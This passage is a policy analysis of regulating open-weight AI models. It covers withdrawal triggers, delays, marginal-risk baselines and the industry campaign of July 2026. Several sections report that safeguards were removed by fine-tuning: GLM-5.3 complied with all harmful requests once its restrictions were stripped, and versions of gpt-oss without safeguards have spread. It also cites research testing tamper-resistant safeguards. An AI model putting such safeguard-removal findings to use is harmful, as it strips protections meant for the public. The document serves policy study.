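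The same rule formally deleted the AI Diffusion Rule's export category for model weights, which had exempted published ones anyway.

### Buyers, users and owners

Governments have the most control over their own purchases. In February 2025 Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's apps and services from official devices. Such an order applies to existing copies as well as new ones, because the government is instructing its own staff.

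Excluding a model gets complicated once other models have been adapted from it. Most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻. An agency that excludes a Chinese model has to ask each supplier which models its product descends from and decide how many generations back the exclusion applies. The agency can at least require an answer, because the supplier wants the contract.

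Private companies are somewhat harder to reach, but they keep records and can be sued. Their licences may help. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that unrestricted licences were losing share to licences with acceptable-use policies, which let a developer act against a customer who breaks the terms. A ban on commercial use would still mainly affect companies that were doing no harm. For example, a firm that had spent months adapting Heron to sort insurance claims would have to start again with another model.

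A ban on possession is the only measure that directly covers copies held by criminals, but it is also the hardest to enforce. The alternative is to stop new supply and let people keep what they already own, as the US did with some guns. From September 1994 to September 2004, federal law banned the manufacture and sale to civilians of certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. Weapons and magazines made before the ban remained legal to own and resell.

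Christopher Koper, Daniel Woods and Jeffrey Roth evaluated the US ban on assault weapons and large magazines in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (2004), a report for the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. When the ban began, Americans owned more than 1.5 million assault weapons and about 25 million guns with large magazines. The share of gun crimes involving assault weapons then fell by 17% to 72% in the six cities studied, but criminals had used these weapons in only about 2% to 8% of gun crimes before the ban. They used large magazines far more often, and the researchers found no such fall for those. They thought the likely reason was the large existing stock, to which importers had legally added another 4.7 million magazines made before the ban. The researchers expected a renewed ban to have a small effect on gun violence,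 perhaps too small to measure.

The same law, with the same treatment of old stock, therefore worked better on assault weapons, which were scarcer than magazines. Model weights resemble the magazines in most respects, but they are harder to restrict because people can make more copies of an old model after the ban almost for free, while old magazines had to come from existing stock. By this comparison, a ban would probably work better on very large models, which relatively few people download and fewer can run. Expensive hardware partly limits their use, as scarcity did for assault weapons, at least until hardware gets cheaper or somebody publishes a good compressed version.

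### What fades without a law, and what does not

The best open models match the scores of the best closed ones after two to five months, according to 凤凰网, and are soon overtaken by newer open models. Most people who want the best available model will therefore drop Heron for its successors without a government order. This solves part of the problem if the successors have better safeguards.

Old models stay in use, however. Of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, 13 dated from 2022 and none from 2026, according to news.baeke.info. Many of these older models are small tools that companies built into their software years ago and have no reason to replace. Frontier models get most of their attention in their first few weeks, so their use probably declines faster, but the files stay online.

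A published model also keeps its abilities after newer models surpass it. If Heron can break into an ordinary company network in September 2026, it will be able to break into a similar network in 2030. Whether such networks still exist will depend on their defenders. Software companies repair flaws, so a model that exploits today's flaws becomes somewhat less useful to attackers each time people install updates, though many hospitals and factories install them late or never. Biology has no equivalent of an update. If a model could give real help to somebody making a dangerous pathogen, that help would be just as useful in ten years, because the pathogen's biology would not have changed much.

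An old model may become more dangerous, because people can fine-tune it with better data, connect it to new tools, or run many copies on cheaper chips. Tests at publication cannot measure what it will do with equipment that does not exist yet.

Regulators often judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. By this measure, Heron becomes less of a problem as equally capable open models appear, and recalling it eventually achieves nothing, because the danger has spread to those models too. OpenAI applied similar reasoning before it released its open model gpt-oss in 2025. It fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks, tested it, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*,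 Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this approach sensible but object that the baseline keeps changing. If every developer compares its model with the latest release, each increase in risk can look small while the total grows.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

This matters more because, at present, a model's safeguards mostly do not stay in place after publication. According to Stokel-Walker, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after Anthropic's researchers removed its safety restrictions.

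Researchers have tried to build safeguards that are harder to remove, with mixed results. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported a method that withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) re-examined this method and another, and found that small changes to the tests could make the protection fail. Qi and colleagues warned that it is easy to overestimate how durable safeguards are, but they did not conclude that durable safeguards are impossible.

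A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts related to biological weapons out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, far more than models protected by earlier methods, with no noticeable loss of other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. It is also unclear how well filtering would work for hacking, since a model that is good at finding and repairing software faults has learned much of what an attacker needs.

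Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss these techniques, although critics have found that they weaken useful abilities or that people can get around them. De Gregorio suggests publishing most of a model while keeping its most sensitive parts under control, but admits that this is technically difficult. A government would have to require any of these protections before publication, because a developer cannot filter the training data of a model that people have already downloaded.

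## Why the trigger for withdrawal tends to come late

A government that has to act before publication needs to act quickly, but a provisional exemption builds in delay. Someone has to notice that a model has crossed the threshold for withdrawal, officials have to decide what to do, and the new rule has to take effect. Meanwhile, developers keep publishing models.

### Noticing, deciding and taking effect

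Testers can identify a model's risks quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot opened its Kimi K3 model to customers on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test AI models, published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had given the model ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it once, and its safeguards did not interfere.

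Four days before the weights were due, both governments knew that the model could take over a small, badly defended network if somebody gave it a way in. Working quickly left them somewhat less certain. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only a few tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

Testers had those days only because Moonshot launched the service before publishing the weights. It took the same approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launching the service on October 23 and planning to publish the weights on November 4 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). A developer that publishes the weights on launch day leaves testers no time before the weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that without testing in advance, people may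 not learn that a model is dangerous until somebody has misused it.

Deciding takes longer. Four months after American officials said they were considering adding open models to the review, they had neither announced a decision nor settled the basic terms. In September a source told Axios that the government was in effect leaving companies to recognise a new frontier model when they made one (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

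The November rule on renting chips shows that most of the delay can come before an agency issues a rule. BIS began limiting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022 but left the rental loophole open for four years. The rule closing it took effect on November 19, three days after BIS filed it, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS also took 18 months to formally remove most of the AI Diffusion Rule after announcing that it would not enforce it, and Morrison Foerster notes that in between it was unclear which parts still applied.

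After the decision, the delay depends on the legal instrument. A letter to one company can work within hours, as it did with Anthropic in June, but only if a law already authorises it and the company still controls the model. An interim final rule, which a US agency puts into force before it considers comments, takes days. BIS can use one for export controls, but most other agencies must normally go through notice and comment, in which they publish a proposal, collect comments, answer them and then usually wait at least 30 days before the final rule applies. The whole process probably takes a year or more.

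The nearest European equivalent of the American letter is the Commission's power to designate a single model. Changing the 10^25 FLOP threshold for everyone takes a delegated act, which the European Parliament and the Council have three months to block, or six if either extends the period. The time needed to pass a statute varies most. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to taking effect, which is fast for the EU, while the original AI Act took more than three years.

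### How many models escape

To estimate how many models escape, multiply the delay by the rate of new releases and add the model that set off the trigger.

Epoch AI's table of model scores lists at least eleven open-weight models that leading developers released between late May 2025 and late April 2026, about one a month. The pace has roughly held since then. Releases between June and December 1 include GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo.

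Suppose a government needs one month to notice a dangerous model and four months to decide, which is how long the American decision on open models has taken so far. The instrument then makes a large difference:

| Instrument | From decision to effect | Models already published |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to one company | Hours | About 6 |
| US interim final rule | Days | About 6 |
| EU delegated act | 3 to 6 months | 9 to 12 |
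| US notice and comment | About 12 months | About 18 |
| Statute | 8 months (Digital Omnibus) to 39 months (AI Act) | 14 to 45 |

The table assumes that every leading model released after the first dangerous one is also dangerous. This is roughly right for the strongest models, since each tends to be more capable than the last. In "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average, and Kimi K3, released about a month later, reached step 17. But the eleven models in Epoch AI's table also include Google's Gemma 4 31B, which is small and might not be dangerous.

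The table also assumes that the government can regulate every developer. Nine of the eleven models came from Chinese companies, which an American rule on developers would not have stopped, however quickly it was applied. One lobbyist told Axios that the White House framework was never going to be the right tool for models like Kimi K3. If only the two American models count, a five-month delay lets about two models escape the rule instead of six. That count is better for the regulator, but it doesn't reduce the risk of hacking, because the Chinese weights are just as easy to download.

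A government may also speed up releases by announcing that it might end the exemption, because a developer with a nearly finished model then has a reason to publish early.

If the trigger depends on testing published models, even a government that acted instantly would be too late for the first model that met it. Suppose the exemption ends once any published model can break into an ordinary company network, and a model called Heron is the first that can. Its developer published it under the exemption because no earlier model had met the trigger, and 60,000 people may have it by the time anyone runs the test.

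### Fixed triggers

A fixed trigger is a number, such as an amount of training computation or a test score. Developers know in advance where they stand, but the number means less as the technology changes.

The European threshold is already out of date in this sense. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, which puts it above the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24, a little over a quarter as much, and is below the threshold. Yet on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-4 scores 126 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148. GPT-5 scores 150, and its training took perhaps eleven times as much computation as Kimi K2.5's, though Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Developers have learned to get more out of the same amount of computation, so a threshold that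 covered the strongest model of 2023 now excludes much stronger ones. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but someone has to notice the model first.

A test can become too easy to serve as a legal trigger. In its evaluation of the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave several models competition mathematics problems from 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved all of them, and the much cheaper GPT-5.4 mini solved 90%. A law that used this test to identify the most capable models would now include small ones as well. On CAISI's own set of difficult hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and GPT-5.4 mini scored 32%.

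Lawmakers can also choose a test that seems far beyond current models, and models can then pass it within months. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long hacking operations. Closed models began to solve some of its tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so that summer.

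The exact wording of a test trigger also affects when it is met. If the condition had been one complete run through "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 would have met it in July. If it had been success in at least half the attempts, only the best closed models would have met it, with six and seven successes out of ten. Neither condition is obviously right. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can easily try again, but the simulation has no defenders, and in a real network the nine failures might set off an alarm.

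### Relative triggers and the open–closed gap

A relative trigger compares open models with closed ones. The White House seems to have this kind in mind, since officials have said they would add open models to the review once those models reached the frontier. The trigger does not go out of date, because the frontier moves with the technology. But if open models keep trailing by a steady margin, it never fires.

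Suppose open models reach each level of ability four months after closed ones. A closed model becomes able to break into ordinary company networks in January, and an open model can do the same in May. By then closed models have improved for another four months, so open models remain behind the frontier and the exemption stands. It will still stand a year later, when open models can do things that no model could do in January.

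The latest measurement is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which took the best open models on December 3, 2026, and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. The best open model overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Ergo, which anyone has been able to download since December 1, has the same general score as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that Anthropic had to withdraw in June. This does not show that Ergo is equally good at hacking, which the index does not measure separately. But matching a withdrawn model would not meet a trigger that requires open models to reach the frontier, because the frontier is now Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 368 to Ergo's 323.

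Other measurements mostly put the gap at between four and eight months, depending on the test:

- Across many abilities, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can finish.
- For hacking, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July that the gap had narrowed to between four and seven months, from between six and ten for most of 2025. In October, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.
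- On tests that developers cannot see in advance, the gap is wider. *How far behind are open models?* found eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones.

Whether a trigger fires can depend on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI's evaluation, which included unpublished tests, put it about eight months behind. A trigger set to fire when the gap fell below three months would fire on DeepSeek's results but not on CAISI's.

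A trigger based on a small gap would also switch on and off, because the gap shrinks with each strong open release and then grows until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind a month later, although the model had not changed.

As of June 2026, open models' average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months, though some people expect it to close by itself. That month, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) jokingly extended the trend on a single benchmark and projected that open models would catch up around December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

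A steady gap between open models and the leading ones is not reassuring, because a model can do damage without being the best. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's business so large. A trailing model may also be cheaper to use. UK AISI found that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

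The gap does give governments some warning, because an open model will probably cross the line several months after a closed one does. With a gap of four to seven months and a delay of five, a regulator that started when the closed model crossed might just finish in time, but only with a fast instrument like a letter or an interim final rule. The regulator would also be relying on a forecast, and UK AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

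### The value of waiting

A late trigger matters more here than in most regulation because nobody can take the weights back. Two 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, studied the general problem through choices such as whether to build on a natural area that nobody can restore. If people will know more later, someone who only weighs today's average costs against average benefits will build too readily, because waiting leaves both choices open while building rules out preservation.

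A simple version for model weights needs three quantities. Publishing now brings a benefit *b*. With probability *p* the model proves dangerous and causes harm *L*. If nobody can undo the release or limit the harm, publishing now makes sense only if

*b* > *pL*

If *b* = 10, *L* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.05, the expected harm is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, five times the benefit, so the developer should not publish.

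Later measures, such as deleting copies from websites or repairing software, can still avert some of the harm. If they avert a share *r* of it, the test becomes

*b* > *p*(1 − *r*)*L*

With *r* = 0.9, the expected harm falls to 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 5, and publishing now passes. The break-even point with these numbers is *r* = 0.8, so defending a provisional exemption for such a model means assuming that the government can later prevent at least four fifths of the harm.

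The delay limits how large *r* can be. If the harm would be spread evenly over ten months and the government acts after five, *r* cannot be more than 0.5, even if its measures then work perfectly. The expected harm is then at least 25, and the model fails the test. If the harm would be spread evenly over five years, perfect measures could still avert more than 90% of it after a five-month delay. The bet is therefore worst for dangers that arrive quickly, such as a wave of attacks on unrepaired flaws.

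These tests compare publishing now with never publishing. A developer can also wait, find out whether the model is dangerous, and publish it only if it is not. If waiting has no drawbacks and always gives the right answer, its expected value is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Publishing now is worth 10 − 5 = 5, even with *r* = 0.9. As the economists argue, waiting is better here even though publishing passed the test.

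Waiting does reduce the benefit of publishing, and in this example publishing now becomes the better choice once the delay destroys about 4.7 of the 10 units of benefit. That could easily happen to a model that newer ones will overtake within a few months, but it is much less likely for a small tool that companies will use for years. Waiting may also fail to settle the question, because some safety research needs outsiders to have the weights.

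However, a developer can use the time before release to make the model safer. Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Defenders can also prepare. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a short window in which organisations can use the strongest closed models to strengthen their systems.

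The model leaves out what defenders gain from the weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a criminal gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. If Delangue is right, *b* is larger and *L* smaller than they look. Papadatos's objection is strongest for organisations that are slow to install updates, which are also the most likely to suffer from a model like Heron.

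The model also assumes that one developer's decision settles whether the danger exists. Strong open models come out about every month, so another company may soon publish one that is equally capable. If there is a 90% chance that its release would cause the same harm anyway, only a tenth of the expected harm of 50 depends on the first developer, and publishing passes the test even with *r* = 0. Every other developer can make the same calculation, so they can all publish and together cause the harm that each expected to happen anyway. A rule that binds all of them would avoid this, but no government can impose one on both American and Chinese companies.

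Nobody knows *p* either. With *r* = 0, the test changes from pass to fail at *p* = 1%, and a few days of testing cannot reliably distinguish a 1% chance of disaster from a 5% one. The developer makes the first estimate of *p*, and it gets much of the benefit while other people suffer most of the harm.

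## How an exemption becomes harder to remove

A government that misses a chance to end an exemption can try again later, but removing it usually gets harder. Each published model makes the next one look less dangerous by comparison, and more companies and researchers build on open models and would lose something if the supply stopped. This process is called a ratchet because each step is easier to take than to reverse. It leads to entrenchment, in which a rule becomes politically or legally harder to change the longer it stands.

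### Small steps and a moving baseline

Regulators who judge a release by its marginal risk compare it with what people can already do, so each published model raises the baseline for the next one.

Suppose a regulator scores models from 0 to 100 for how much they would help an attacker, and approves any open release that scores at most 10 points above the highest-scoring open model. That model scores 20 at first. Every quarter for three years, somebody publishes a model that scores 5 points higher than the last. The regulator approves all twelve, and the top score reaches 80. The regulator would have refused to approve a model scoring 80 on the first day, because it would have added 60 points.

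The limit restricts the size of each increase but not how often increases happen. Leading developers now publish an open model about once a month, and at 5 points a month the same total increase takes one year. Small differences are also hard to measure. If testers give each model ten attempts at a simulated attack, they cannot reliably distinguish a model that succeeds once from one that succeeds twice, so a developer can honestly report no significant increase every time.

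The result depends heavily on the baseline, and developers do not agree on one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that they compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, among others. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (2026), the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, and the leading open models did about as well. Compared with its rivals, then, gpt-oss added very little. But the best models on that test also came within five points of the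 estimated score of human experts, so all of them might add a great deal compared with a world in which an amateur has no expert to ask.

OpenAI's researchers said they gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because they could do so little after publishing the weights. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, calling it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release against the previous one. OpenAI's reasoning is weak when the baseline includes closed models, because a company can later switch off a closed model while the open model that looked harmless beside it remains available. The reasoning holds up better when the baseline consists of open models, since those are permanent too.

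### The case for marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technology, because the debate had become muddled. Researchers had shown that a model would answer a dangerous question but had not checked whether a search engine would answer it just as well. For threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, the paper found too little research to determine the marginal risk. Nearly a year later, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that most research still did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models.

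The approach is hard to fault for a single decision. If 60,000 people already have Heron, the dangerous open model from the earlier example, refusing permission for another company's equally capable model protects almost nobody. It also deprives users of a model that might be cheaper or better in their language. A regulator with a fixed limit would keep refusing such models long after this had stopped doing any good.

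A defender of marginal risk can also reply to the 60-point example that the size of the steps doesn't matter. Suppose each of the twelve models adds 5 points of risk and 6 points of benefit. The benefits then total 72 and the risks 60, so the regulator was right to approve every step and would have been wrong to refuse the single jump. If each model adds only 4 points of benefit, the regulator should have refused all twelve.

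This answer fails in two common situations. A regulator may approve a small step because it is small, without asking whether its benefits outweigh its added risk. Or harm may grow faster than the score. A model that can guide somebody through nine of the ten stages of making a dangerous pathogen may do little harm, while the next model, which adds the tenth, may be a disaster even though it improves on its predecessor no more than earlier models did. Small steps do give defenders time to adapt between them, which a jump does not.

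*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as hacking, but recommends measuring the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The paper leaves open whether the baseline should include existing AI systems. If the baseline includes them, the total risk can rise unnoticed, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls a "boiling frog" effect. A regulator could avoid this by also keeping one baseline fixed, such as the risk on the day the exemption began. It would then know both that a release adds, say, 5 points to the risk from the latest model and that it brings the total to 60.

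### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration wrote a moving baseline into law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not to export published weights. The bureau knew of no open model above that threshold and judged that "for now" the benefits of free publication outweighed the risks, which it promised to keep monitoring.

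The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model's weights if a better model was free to download. Each open model that set a new record, even one from a Chinese company, would have loosened American export controls by raising the limit below which American companies could export closed models freely.

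If the rule had been in force in November 2026, the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have exempted the weights of Claude Fable 5 from the licence requirement, because Fable 5 has a lower general score than K3.1 Pro. The Commerce Department had restricted Fable 5 in June.

The reasoning was sound for preventing theft, but it tied the control on closed models to the exemption for open ones. Once published open models had raised the line, ending the exemption for future ones would not have lowered it, because the earlier models would still have been public.

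None of this happened, because the Trump administration dropped the rule days before the companies' compliance deadline of May 15, 2025. BIS promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, that the department sent other agencies a draft rule on chip exports in late February 2026 but withdrew it on March 13 without giving a reason. The Diffusion Rule was easy to remove because it was four months old, the chip industry disliked it and hardly anyone had arranged their business around it. The free publication of weights has had much longer to gain supporters.

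### Foreign availability

BIS also said it left weaker models uncontrolled because companies abroad already supplied them, so an American control would have been ineffective. US export law has recognized this argument for decades under the name "foreign availability". Under the Export Administration Regulations, foreign availability exists when a source outside the US supplies enough of a comparable item to make the American control ineffective. In July 1989 the Commerce Department relied on it to lift controls on exports of ordinary desktop computers to the Soviet bloc, over the Defense Department's objections, because companies in other countries were making similar machines. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 retains the idea in a general policy statement that controls the US imposes alone are less effective when foreign sources widely supply the item.

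Model weights meet this test much more easily than computers do, because one published copy can supply everyone, while a foreign computer maker has to build and ship enough machines to satisfy demand. The finding also becomes permanent. The president could keep a control on computers in place while persuading other countries to cut off their own exports, but once a model is published, diplomacy can only affect later models.

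Because of Chinese releases, the main argument against restricting American open models is now that making US developers wait for a review would lead users to download more Chinese models, and attackers would lose nothing. In July 2026, AP (2026) described artificial intelligence as China's hot new product in the United States, and Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that American companies were turning to Chinese open models because they were cheaper and, after Moonshot's Kimi K3, almost as good as domestic ones.

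This argument is correct up to a point. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, trails China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a ban on publishing Ergo would have kept little from an attacker. But the argument gives no reason to exempt an American open model that would be the strongest in the world, and it applies poorly to abilities in which the Chinese models are weak. If an American company takes the lead, Chinese officials can use the same argument against restricting their own models.

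### Who would lose from a withdrawal

The comparison with other models makes withdrawal look less useful, and the growing number of users makes it politically riskier. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a large group whose members each have little at stake.

Suppose that ending the exemption for models like Heron would prevent $3 billion of damage from hacking and fraud each year, spread evenly over 300 million people, and would cost 200 companies $1 billion in total. Each company would lose $5 million, which is enough to justify hiring a lobbyist. Each person would gain $10, and few people would write to a senator over that amount, particularly since they would get it anyway if others wrote. The withdrawal might therefore fail even though its benefits would be three times its cost.

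Gordon Tullock's *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975) shows that the defenders of an exemption need not be making large profits from it, though Olson's argument suggests they would be. Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, and each licence brings its owner an extra $10,000 a year. If investors expect a 5% return, the licence will sell for about $200,000. The first owners, who got their licences free, keep that sum when they sell. The buyers earn only an ordinary return on what they paid, but they would lose $200,000 if the city lifted the limit. The gain was transitional because it went to people who have left the business, and the city is trapped because the loss from lifting the limit would fall on owners who never received a special profit.

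The political scientist Paul Pierson argued that policies change politics. His *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) examines why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut social programmes much less than they had intended. The programmes had created groups of beneficiaries, such as American pensioners, who organised to protect them. Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) calls this policy feedback. A policy gives people money and a reason to organise, and it leads them to make commitments, such as retirement plans, that are expensive to change.

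Open models have produced several groups of this kind. The companies that run them for customers fit Tullock's account best. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any firm with servers can offer a model whose weights are public, and that competition among these firms pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A company that enters this market today will probably make an ordinary profit, but it will have bought or rented servers and hired staff expecting new open models to keep coming. If new releases stopped, it could not easily switch to closed models, because their developers choose who may run them.

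Hugging Face may be an even closer match. Part of the $12.9 billion that Nvidia agreed to pay for the site presumably reflects an expectation that developers will keep publishing models freely. If so, the sellers collect the gain, and Nvidia would bear the loss if the exemption were withdrawn.

Nvidia has a larger interest as a chip maker, because every widely available model creates customers for the chips needed to run it (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by building their own chips. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models want low prices and a choice of suppliers. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could put some welcome pressure on prices and that a ban would set "an awful precedent".

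Researchers have less money, but officials take their argument seriously. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Public bodies seldom sign open letters, but a hospital or ministry that has adapted an open model to keep its records on site would have to pay for a replacement, and would raise this with the responsible minister.

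Unlike Tullock's taxi owners, these groups defend a rule that also benefits consumers. Taxi passengers would gain if the city lifted the limit, but people who use products built on open models pay lower prices because of the exemption, and some of them would lose if it were withdrawn. Opponents of withdrawal are therefore partly protecting their investments and partly giving a fair account of what society would give up. This makes the opposition larger and hard for a politician to dismiss.

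### The campaign of July 2026

These groups organised quickly in July 2026, when the Trump administration debated measures against Chinese open models after Kimi K3 appeared. The measures under discussion included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting.

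On July 24 Nvidia's Jensen Huang used his first post on X to share the open letter defending open weights. The version on Nvidia's website had 25 signatories. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 the same day, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported that the number had reached 235 by August 2.

The companies that joined later, according to the longer list Microsoft published, include chip makers (AMD and Intel), many hosting companies, investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, and Unsloth, which publishes compressed models. They also include Spotify, DoorDash, Comcast and Siemens, whose main business is not AI. As Pierson's account predicts, companies that only use open models had come to see a threat to those models as a threat to their own plans.

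Google and OpenAI also signed the letter, although they sell mostly closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* argues that a company's business model helps predict its position, and these two fit the pattern poorly. Forlini suggests that OpenAI, which had just had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly feared a government that decides which models companies may offer. Signing also committed nobody to very much, because the letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", a phrase that a supporter of later restrictions could accept.

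The administration backed away from a ban and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder. On August 4, eleven days after the letter, it showed companies a review framework that left out open models. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, but other explanations are possible. People in the industry did not expect harsh measures before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit in September, and the framework depended on voluntary cooperation, which Chinese developers were unlikely to offer. Officials also told the companies that day that they might add open models later.

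Similar proposals had failed a year earlier without any open letter. According to *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to them without a licence. It also circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models. The White House considered allowing companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, and two security agencies considered issuing an official warning. Officials who wanted to protect innovation from regulation stopped all four.

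The defenders of open models therefore had allies inside the government before they collected 235 signatures. Some of those allies have since left, including White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and Axios reported in July that officials worried about national security had gained influence. Staff changes could undo the campaign's gains more easily than entrenchment theory suggests. One source expected restrictions to come through procurement rules and pressure on individual companies, which are harder to organise against than a ban.

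All these measures concerned Chinese models, and none would have ended an exemption for American developers. The industry still defended open models as a whole, and it has more of them to defend each month. Capelouto (2026), in *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear*, reported in early October that several Western companies had released open models within a week. The Manhattan Institute proposes going further than an exemption by protecting the leading laboratories from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule after independent risk evaluations. The evaluations would improve on today's exemption. But developers would plan around the schedule, as the institute intends, and a government that later wanted to stop the releases would have to break the agreement.

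### Anthropic's reply and the charge of regulatory capture

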